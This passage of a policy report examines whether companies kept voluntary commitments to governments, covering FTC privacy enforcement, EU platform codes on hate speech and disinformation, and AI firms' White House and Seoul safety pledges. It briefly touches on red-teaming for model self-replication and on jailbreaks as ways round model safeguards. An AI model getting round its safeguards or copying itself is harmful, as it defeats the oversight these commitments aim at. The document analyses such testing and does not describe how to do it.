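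The imbalance exists because false claims of membership are easier to catch than misuse of data. An official can check a company's website against the Department's list, but detecting misuse requires knowing what happened inside the company. The cases about conduct mostly arose after the conduct or its effects had become visible. Gmail users could see what Buzz had done. GoDaddy, a web hosting company, suffered several major security breaches between 2019 and 2022 before the FTC charged it in January 2025 with misleading customers about its security, including by claiming to comply with Privacy Shield, which required reasonable measures to protect personal information. According to the complaint, GoDaddy hadn't kept a proper inventory of its equipment and software, and hadn't adequately monitored its systems for attacks.

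Most lapses look more like forgetfulness than a deliberate choice. Renewing took little effort compared with changing how a company handles data, so companies had little to gain by skipping it. Lawsuits over expired certifications are a reasonable way to make companies keep them current, but the number of such lawsuits is a very poor measure of how companies treated Europeans' data.

### What consent orders added

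The six companies in 2009 paid no fine. Each settled by accepting a consent order, which a company agrees to obey without admitting that it broke the law. The order barred the company from misrepresenting its membership in any privacy, security or other compliance programme run by a government or anyone else. Once the FTC made the order final, it had the force of law, and each later violation could bring a fine of up to $16,000. By the time of the GoDaddy case, the maximum had risen to $51,744.

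Such an order covers more than the original promise. Google's 2011 order prohibited future misrepresentations about privacy in general and imposed independent audits for 20 years. It was also the first FTC settlement to require a comprehensive privacy programme. GoDaddy's order, which the FTC finalised in May 2025, requires a security programme, reviewed every two years by an outside assessor. Leaving Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield would not have released either company from these duties.

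In 2012 the FTC charged Google with violating the earlier order. Google had told people using Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies (small files used to track a user across websites) or show them targeted advertisements, and the FTC alleged that this was untrue. Because Google was already under the order, it could be fined for the misleading statement. It agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the agency had obtained for breach of one of its orders, and to disable the cookies. A federal court in California approved the penalty that November (FTC, 2012).

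The Safari promise was unrelated to Safe Harbor. If Google had not already been under an order, the FTC would probably have handled the episode as it did the Buzz case, with a new order and no fine. Facebook also came under an FTC order, and later paid a far larger penalty than Google's for breaking it.

In the model from the first section, a consent order raises both p, because auditors visit, and L, because a breach now carries a fine. Before the order, L consists mainly of embarrassment, legal bills and the prospect of the order itself, so a company stands to lose less from a first breach than from one after the order.

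How much L rises depends on how the agency counts violations. At $16,000 per violation, the $22.5 million penalty covers about 1,400 violations, far fewer than there would be if every misled Safari user counted as one. The sum was small for a company of Google's size. The duty to disable the cookies and the risk of a heavier penalty next time may have mattered more.

### Why good conduct could not save the schemes

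The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ended Safe Harbor in 2015 by annulling the adequacy decision behind it. The case arose from Schrems's complaint about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States and did not concern false claims or lapsed certificates. In 2020, in a second Schrems case, the Court also annulled the adequacy decision behind Privacy Shield, as Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework* recounts. noyb, a party to the dispute, says the Court annulled both decisions because of American surveillance laws and because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge surveillance in an American court.

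No company could have fixed either problem, because a company's promise to follow the principles did not bind an intelligence agency with legal power to collect the data. Each judgment removed the certificate's legal value for every member at once, including those that had kept every principle. Members had to stop their transfers or find another legal basis for them, such as standard contract terms approved by the European Commission.

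The promises remained enforceable in the United States. The FTC's case against GoDaddy relied partly on claims about Privacy Shield, although the Court of Justice had struck down the European decision behind it more than four years earlier. But the Schrems judgments took away companies' main reason to join and to renew their certificates, which no longer allowed them to receive European data.

### The Data Privacy Framework

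The European Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, for the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. Companies still certify themselves every year and answer to the FTC, but the Department of Commerce checks more before it lists them. According to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the Department reads a company's draft privacy policy and asks the complaints body named in it whether the company has registered. The company may publish the policy and join the list only after these checks.

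This stage would now reveal several of the failures in Connolly's table. The Department also sends reminders a month, two weeks and a day before a certificate expires, and moves companies that don't renew to a separate public list with the reason. A company that withdraws must delete or return the European data it holds, keep applying the principles to it, or protect it by another approved means.

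By the July 2024 review meeting, more than 2,800 companies had joined and the Department had rejected 33 applications. The rejection rate was low, but the Department usually helps applicants correct their mistakes.

Much less happens after a company joins. In the first year the Department relied mainly on occasional searches of the web and social media. It found no breaches of the principles and referred no company to the FTC, but this is weak evidence that companies complied, because such searches can't show how a company uses its data. The FTC said that it looked for violations of the Framework in every privacy investigation and that several certified companies were under investigation. By the time of the report in October 2024, it had issued no enforcement decision under the Framework. The Commission asked the Department to check companies more systematically and the FTC to run sweeps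 focused on particular requirements or industries.

Few eligible complaints have come from the public. BBB National Programs, one of the private bodies that handle complaints, received 87 from Europeans in the first year, but only two were eligible. It closed both when the complainants stopped replying. VeraSafe, another such body, received 26, of which six were eligible. The numbers may be low because companies are behaving well, but it is at least as likely that most people never learn which American company holds their data, let alone which complaints body it chose.

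The Framework survived its first court challenge on 3 September 2025, when the EU's General Court dismissed a case brought by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, to annul the 2023 decision. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the judges accepted that American law now limits surveillance and provides several layers of oversight, partly through an executive order. They assessed the law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision. EU Law Analysis (2025) criticises this as a departure from earlier rulings, which had looked at the situation at the time of the appeal.

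Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing judges of the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance, do not make it independent.
- Legislation did not establish that court.
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.
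- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection.

All four concern the American government, so even full compliance by the certified companies would not help defeat the appeal. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. Duball (2026) reported that day, in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, that the framework had more than 3,700 participants.

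A newer dispute concerns the enforcement of company promises. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. Until then, a president could remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, a protection the European Commission had cited in its 2023 decision. In the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), who chairs the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, asked the European Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the Framework.

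Alex Greenstein, who runs the Framework at the Department of Commerce, sees no practical effect. He argues that the FTC is still able and obliged to enforce companies' public commitments, and that a complaint must pass through the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration before it reaches the FTC. His second argument is weaker because so few eligible complaints enter the system that enforcement depends largely on the FTC's willingness to open cases itself, which a president could now influence. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the power to dismiss commissioners at will is enough to put the agency below the European standard of independence, even if the president can't give it direct orders.

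No one knows whether a president would use this power to protect a company that broke its privacy promises. Louisa Klingvall, the European Commission official responsible for data flows, said at the conference where Greenstein spoke that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the Framework and that the Commission was still assessing it. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a challenge based on the ruling, but they had not filed it by the time of Duball's report.

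## Did internet platforms keep their agreements with European governments?

Outsiders could check whether a company held a current privacy certificate, but not what it did with Europeans' data. A promise to remove illegal posts is easier to test, because anyone can report a post and check the next day whether it is still there. Campaign groups and public bodies in Europe have run such tests since 2016, and the results show how internet platforms behaved after promising governments to act against hate speech. There is much less evidence on a later agreement about disinformation.

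### The EU's hate speech code

On 31 May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a Code of Conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove or block the posts where necessary. Illegal hate speech here means publicly inciting violence or hatred against a group defined by characteristics such as race, religion or ethnic origin. EU countries had agreed in 2008 to make this a crime. The code carried no penalty, but the companies accepted it under threat of legislation, according to *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* (Bukovská, 2019). Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and others joined later.

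Michalon (2025) describes in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* how the Commission measured the results. Roughly once a year, for about six weeks, civil society groups looked for posts they believed to be illegal and reported them as ordinary users. If the platform ignored a report, the group tried again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a platform treats as more reliable. The groups recorded how quickly the platform responded and whether the post disappeared, and the Commission published the totals. Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh.

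The January 2018 figures below come from Wahl's *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive*. The rest come from two European Commission documents, *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) and the factsheet *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Results published | Reported posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
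| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 81% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The companies had promised to review more than half of reports within a day. As a group, they broke that promise in 2016 and kept it in all the later rounds shown here. Twitter was the slowest in 2022, but its rate of 54% still met the promise. A platform's rate could have fallen from 90% to 51% without breaking the promise. The code set no target for removals, because a reviewer could conclude that a post was legal and within the platform's rules.

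### Why the figures rose and then fell

The Commission credited the code with the early improvement, and the companies did invest in carrying it out. By 2019 Facebook had about 15,000 people reviewing content, and YouTube had increased its trusted flaggers specialising in hate speech from 10 to 46. But the signatories covered 96% of the European market, so there was no comparable group of platforms outside the code. Germany also passed a law in 2017 that threatened platforms with heavy fines, which may account for part of the improvement. Bukovská raises another possibility, that the groups had learned which posts the companies would agree to remove.

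The fall is harder to explain. The threat of legislation may have stopped working, because by spring 2022 the EU was close to adopting the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms directly, and good test results would no longer prevent it. However, removals had already dropped in 2021, and a company that expects a law also has a reason to prepare for it. Groups that ran their own tests in 2020 and 2021 thought the pandemic had distracted the platforms. Twitter's sale to Elon Musk can't be the cause, because the 2022 tests ran from 28 March to 13 May and he bought the company that October.

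The official results probably also overstate how quickly the platforms normally acted. The Commission told the companies roughly when each round of testing would take place, and they would have recognised it anyway from the sudden run of similar reports. One participant told Michalon in 2019 that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during testing. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew, but doubted that it changed how they handled hate speech.

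Some of the groups tested this by reporting posts again when no official round was under way. In Feijoo and Berecz's *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021*, which covers 658 posts in five countries, the platforms reviewed 75.6% of reports within 24 hours, compared with 88.1% in the same countries during the official round. Removal rates hardly differed (60.5%, against 62.8% in the official round). Schoorl and Feijoo's *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022*, which covers a smaller test the next year, found a large difference only for YouTube, which removed 37% of the reported posts after removing 92% in the official round a few weeks earlier. Facebook's removal rate was the same in both, and TikTok's was higher in the unannounced test. The test covered only 269 posts across five platforms, so the YouTube sample must have been small.

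The companies could anticipate every official round, so this problem affects the level of the figures more than the trend. But a platform that passed with 54% may well have failed for the rest of the year. Michalon reports that a larger project, which tested five platforms continuously from 2023, found most of them well short of their commitments.

The Commission held no official round of testing in 2023 or 2024 while it negotiated a new version of the code. The first test of that version, in November and December 2025, produced a removal rate of 60.6% and a 24-hour review rate of 57.7%, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The method had changed too much to compare these rates with those from earlier years.

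Whether 57.7% meets the commitment depends on the threshold. Agence Europe reported in January 2025 that platforms had to review two-thirds of reports within a day. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) uses a threshold of 50% and concludes that the platforms kept their commitment. INACH (2026), the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the tests, is less positive about YouTube, which answered only 20% of reports from INACH members within 24 hours. The Commission and INACH may be counting different things. Every tested platform except X (formerly Twitter) disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the groups had used the wrong reporting channel.

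### What a removal rate leaves out

A removal rate measures how often a platform agrees with the people who reported the posts. Bukovská points out that a rise may mean the platform has become better at finding illegal speech, or only that it accepts reports more readily. The groups reported only posts they considered illegal, so a platform that deleted every reported post would have scored 100%. To detect wrongful removals, the groups would also have had to report some legal posts and count how many the platform removed.

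How often the companies disagreed with the groups' reports gives some indication of how often the groups were wrong. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of reports and Instagram with 16.4%, but YouTube with only 3%. Facebook removed 69% of the reported posts. If it left up every post it considered acceptable, about 15% of the reported posts stayed online even though Facebook did not dispute the reports.

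Facebook also received 1.1 million appeals over hate speech decisions in the first three months of 2019 and restored 130,000 items, or about 12% of the number appealed. These are only the mistakes that Facebook admitted after a user appealed. Many people whose posts are removed never appeal, and Facebook may have wrongly rejected some appeals.

Results differed greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. In one set of independent tests that Michalon describes, platforms assessed 98% of the reports from Estonia and 2% of those from Romania, though each country submitted 100 reports or fewer. In the 2025 round, platforms removed none of the Maltese texts or videos the groups reported, even when the groups supplied a translation. The groups also found that X often blocked a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere, and that Facebook and Instagram sometimes reduced a post's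 visibility instead of deleting it. Blocking may be all that national law requires, but it makes a simple count of removals less meaningful.

A removal rate also doesn't measure how much hate speech there is. The Commission cited a study of about 175 prolific "haters" on Twitter, whose hateful tweets fell from 60,000 in 2016 to 7,400 by 2018. But people chosen for being unusually active in one year would probably have become less active anyway, and some may have moved to other sites.

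### The free-speech objection

Bukovská works for ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, and she objects to the code even if the companies keep it perfectly. A government that wants to suppress speech by law has to pass the law openly and defend it in court, but the Commission obtained removals by agreement. It showed member states the text only days before publication, and two digital rights organisations, EDRi and Access Now, walked out of the talks over the secrecy. Under the code, company staff decide what is illegal, and a user whose post is deleted has no guaranteed appeal. Police could also use the code to press for the removal of posts they had no legal power to ban.

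The Commission told its critics that the code was not a legal document, gave governments no right to take anything down, and covered only speech that was already illegal. EUbusiness' *Code of Conduct on countering illegal online hate speech 2nd monitoring* (2017) reproduces the Commission's questions and answers.

The first two points are true but don't help the user much, since without an official order there is nothing to challenge in court. The third is weaker than it looks, because a company's own rules can forbid speech that the law allows. Under the Council of the European Union's *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016), companies were to check a report against their own rules first and against national law "where necessary".

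The Digital Services Act, a binding law, later dealt with part of this objection by requiring platforms to give reasons for removing a post and to offer an appeal, which gave users more protection than the voluntary code had. ARTICLE 19 still regards voluntary schemes as less intrusive in principle, provided companies are genuinely free to refuse them and free-speech groups help write them.

### Germany's agreement and the law that followed

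The Commission had borrowed its testing method from Germany. In 2015 the German justice ministry set up a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter, and that December the companies pledged to remove offensive posts within 24 hours, according to DW's *Maas threatens sanctions over hate speech posts* (2016). Specifically, they agreed that within that time they would delete most reported posts that broke German law. This was stricter than the later EU promise, which let a company meet the deadline by reviewing a post and leaving it up.

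The government paid jugendschutz.net, a German organisation that protects young people online, to test the platforms. *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017) covers 540 posts that the organisation judged criminal, 180 on each platform. Staff first reported each post from an ordinary account with no visible link to the organisation, and checked it after 24 hours, 48 hours and a week. They then reported whatever was left through an official account, where the platform accepted one, and finally by email to a contact at the company.

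| | Removed after an ordinary report, summer 2016 | Removed after an ordinary report, early 2017 | Removed after every channel, early 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 93% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Only YouTube kept the promise. Facebook removed a third of the posts within 24 hours of an ordinary report, and Twitter removed none. Yet Twitter took down every remaining post after the emails, most within a day. Its staff evidently could recognise illegal posts, so the 1% has more to do with how the company treated ordinary users.

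In November 2016 the German justice minister, Heiko Maas, gave the companies a clear warning. He told reporters that the tests would continue until March and that the government would legislate if removal rates stayed so low, according to Fox Business' *Germany*. YouTube's removal rate then rose sharply, Facebook's fell slightly and Twitter's did not change.

Free-riding may explain part of this, since the law would cover all three companies and YouTube couldn't stop it by behaving well alone. YouTube may have acted for other reasons, such as to reassure advertisers or to prepare for a law it expected.

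On 14 March 2017, the day the results came out, Maas presented a draft law. He said that the companies' commitments had led to "initial improvements" but were not enough (DW). The draft set fines of up to €50 million for a company and €5 million for the person responsible for it in Germany (Fortune, 2017). The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came into force on 1 October 2017. It gave platforms 24 hours or seven days to remove illegal content, depending on the offence. It also required them to have an effective procedure for handling complaints, and to publish reports on complaints if they received more than 100 a year.

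### Did the German law encourage over-removal?

Critics feared that the law would make platforms delete too much. A company risked a large fine for failing to remove illegal posts but no fine for removing legal ones, so a reviewer who had a day to decide on a doubtful post had a strong incentive to delete it.

The first reports suggest that platforms didn't simply delete whatever people complained about. Twitter received 264,000 complaints in the first six months and removed or blocked 11% of the reported content, according to Digiday's *‘Before, it was a black box’*. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online, found that Google and Twitter together rejected almost four-fifths of complaints, and it objected that platforms were removing too little. When it reported illegal videos to YouTube in early 2020, YouTube blocked only 35% of them, and sometimes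 blocked one copy of a video while leaving another online. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% from 2017, because the testers and the material were different.

However, a low removal rate doesn't rule out wrongful removals. If each complaint concerned a single post, Twitter's 11% still amounts to about 29,000 posts, and nobody outside the company checked how many were legal. Many of the rejected complaints may have been frivolous, so the low rate may not reflect how Twitter handled borderline posts. Platforms could also delete a post under their own rules instead of the German law, which reduced their legal risk and kept the decision out of the statistics. The figures are good evidence against mass deletion, but they don't show whether the law made reviewers more cautious in doubtful cases.

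### The disinformation code

The platforms' agreement on disinformation was harder to test. False claims are often legal, so the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation relied mostly on measures other than removing them, such as cutting off advertising income, labelling political advertisements and supporting fact-checkers. The companies reported on their own progress and had no common set of measurements, which made it difficult to compare platforms or tell whether a new policy had achieved anything.

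The 2022 version of the disinformation code was much stronger, with more detailed commitments and an agreement by the major platforms to report every six months. It was intended from the start to gain recognition under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections. Article 45 allows codes of conduct to help with this (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the disinformation code in February 2025, a few weeks after the hate speech code, and the recognition took effect on 1 July.

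The code stayed voluntary after recognition, but signing it carried more legal weight. Independent auditors, who already had to examine these platforms every year, would now check their code commitments too. In return, EUbusiness notes, full adherence could count as an appropriate way of reducing risk under the Act. But when the Commission recognised the hate speech code, it said that taking part does not in itself create a presumption of compliance.

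### Why companies withdrew

Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, about three months before the Act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. In January 2025, just before the code was recognized under the Act, Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments. It remained a signatory, since the code lets each company choose its commitments. By the following month, X (formerly Twitter) was the only major platform outside the code, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*.

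The timing suggests that some companies withdrew because the promises were becoming more serious. While the code was voluntary, a platform could sign up to a commitment and neglect it with little risk. Once auditors were going to check the commitment every year, the platform had to either fulfill it or withdraw from it. Auditors can't find a company in breach of a commitment it has dropped. Selective withdrawal, like quiet rewording, also lets the company report full compliance with its remaining commitments.

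The tightening of the code is probably only part of the explanation. Musk had cut Twitter's moderation staff soon after buying it and might have left any code of this kind. Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the European code didn't apply, so American politics and the companies' own doubts about fact-checking must have mattered too.

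X left the European code on disinformation but still belongs to the one on hate speech, and took part in its 2025 tests. The hate speech code mainly covers posts that national law already forbids, so leaving it would free X from relatively little. Leaving the disinformation code allowed X to stop doing work that no law specifically required, such as cooperating with fact-checkers.

### What the law can punish

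The Commission can't fine a platform for leaving either code. A platform that leaves loses a convenient way to show that it is reducing risks and must convince the Commission by other means. A signatory that breaks a commitment may get a bad audit, and the Commission can consider this when judging whether the platform has met its duties under the Act. Fines, which can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, are for breaches of the Act itself.

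In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, for three breaches: blue "verified" badges that anyone could buy, an inadequate public database of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted access to public data. The Commission did not fine X for leaving the disinformation code two and a half years earlier. The code also covers advertising transparency and access for researchers, but the Act imposes its own duties on both, and these still applied to X after it withdrew.

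On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X has six months to meet the requirements (Novinky.cz, *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X*, 2026). Five days later the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million, much more than it had fined X, for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). It had already penalised another marketplace, Temu.

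Much of the other enforcement in the first half of 2026 concerned children's safety and addictive design (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). Platforms' first reports since the disinformation code gained recognition cover only July to December 2025, so it is too early to tell whether yearly audits will make the remaining signatories keep their commitments or lead more of them to withdraw.

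## What have AI companies promised governments, and what did they do?

Platforms that signed the disinformation code could choose which commitments to accept. AI companies have even more freedom, because their main promise to governments is to write their own safety rules, which each company can revise.

Most of what they have promised is in two pledges.

| | White House commitments | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
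|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024, at a summit in Seoul |
| Made to | The US government | The UK and South Korean governments |
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| Later signatories | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability (September 2023); Apple (July 2024) | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia (February 2025) |
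| Main duty | Eight commitments on testing, security and disclosure | To publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

Of three other similar documents, only Canada's 2023 code on generative AI is clearly a promise to a state, because companies sign it with the federal government. The G7's code of conduct is guidance that governments wrote for developers, and companies don't sign it. Several companies supported a tool for reporting on how they follow it, which the OECD launched in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 came from a nonprofit. They include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

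### The eight White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. Each company promised to:

1. Have its own staff and outside experts attack its models to find dangers ("red-teaming"), with significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, bias and a model's ability to copy itself.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies.
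3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model, including its safety tests and limitations.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
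8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises required very different amounts of effort. The companies would have worked on the eighth anyway, since their business is making useful products. The sixth required them to publish information they might have preferred to keep private, but it set no deadline. This left room for a dispute in 2025 over Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

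The scope was also unclear. Promises that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every leading model since. If it means the time of each release, a company that always releases the second-best model never has to test it. Under either reading, the model-specific promises may have meant little for companies such as Salesforce and Palantir, which were not trying to build the most powerful models.

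Compliance was patchy a year later, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded flaws in its models. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes covered models but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. He thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, because the wording was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied.

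Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, a possible precursor, but this is a weak defence because the commitment lists self-replication separately. Another complaint was that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. This was poor practice, but it is hard to call a breach because the commitment set no minimum length for testing.

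### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul pledge was more specific. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. It also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if it couldn't. "In the extreme", if it couldn't keep risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

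The companies also reaffirmed the eight White House commitments in almost the same words. Ten of the 16 companies that made those commitments to the White House have therefore also made them to the UK and South Korea.

Under one clause, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. The clause covers every numbered paragraph of the pledge, including the one with the promise not to deploy, so a company could argue that it may rewrite even that promise if it explains why. A government could answer that the clause lets companies change their methods but not abandon the goal of managing severe risks. No court or arbitrator is assigned to settle the question. But a company that rewords its framework without telling anyone breaks the pledge on either reading.

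Under the pledge, companies may withhold sensitive information from the public but should still share it with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. Of the 20 companies, only Naver and Samsung are headquartered in South Korea, and none is headquartered in the UK. So although the UK and South Korea received the promise, the American government may know more than they do about whether companies are keeping it.

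### Who published a framework

Four companies had a framework before they signed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists three more, from OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) and Magic (July 2024). The later record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped popularise safety frameworks.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
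|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, Magic, OpenAI |
| Published one later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. So ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had done what they promised and eight had not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight included all three Chinese signatories, but most were from elsewhere. The number that had kept the promise was still 12 in early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

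Some of the eight have better excuses than others. 01.AI and MiniMax joined the pledge on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit began, so they had little time to write a framework, while Mistral and Zhipu had almost nine months. A company that no longer builds leading models could also say that it has little to put in a framework, because the pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

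xAI met the deadline only in form. It published an eight-page draft in February 2025 that covered unspecified future models "not currently in development". The draft also didn't explain how xAI would choose its safeguards, as *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* recounts. xAI said it would publish a revised version by 10 May and missed that date too, though METR's list had a framework from the company by December. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise on time. Its examples include Meta, which had published a framework.

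The four companies with existing frameworks would presumably have kept them without the pledge. Eight of the other 16 published one, several of them around the deadline, which suggests that the fixed date and the press attention at the summit had some effect. But the companies were also copying each other, and lawmakers in Europe and California were preparing to require such documents, so the pledge can't explain all eight frameworks.

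### Promises that the company writes itself

The signatories promised two governments that they would publish a framework. Each company sets the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework, and the governments agreed to these only in outline. A signatory that publishes nothing has clearly broken its promise, but one that publishes a weak framework, or weakens a strong one and gives its reasons, can say that it has kept it.

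The frameworks differ widely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 that existed in December 2025. All 12 explained how the company might update the framework. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three, and Cohere's had none. The Seoul pledge required thresholds and a promise not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks the company can't control. Cohere therefore met the pledge's deadline with a document that left out its most demanding parts.

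Vague wording makes even the stronger frameworks hard to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. They add that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

### Clauses about competitors

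In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

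Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The conditions are better than none, and the duty to announce an adjustment fits the Seoul pledge. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to satisfy, because once a competitor has released a dangerous model, a second one can seem to add little risk. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them, with each of the others staying only slightly more careful.

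Anthropic already had a similar clause in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund's history of it. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, applied whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also press the US government to regulate.

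OpenAI gave more general reasons for its 2025 revision. It said that it had learned from its own testing and from outside experts, and that models were improving so often that it needed automated tests to keep up. It also moved the risk of AI persuasion from the framework to other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference work, says OpenAI removed one provision without listing it among the changes. If so, the omission was a small breach of the Seoul pledge, whether or not the change itself was justified.

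### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The largest revision so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required stricter safeguards for more capable models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic wrote in the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund compare the old policy with the new one.

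| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm | No such promise |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by a state | Anthropic would adopt it at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
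| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In place | Anthropic keeps them whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the strongest security standard as "currently not possible".

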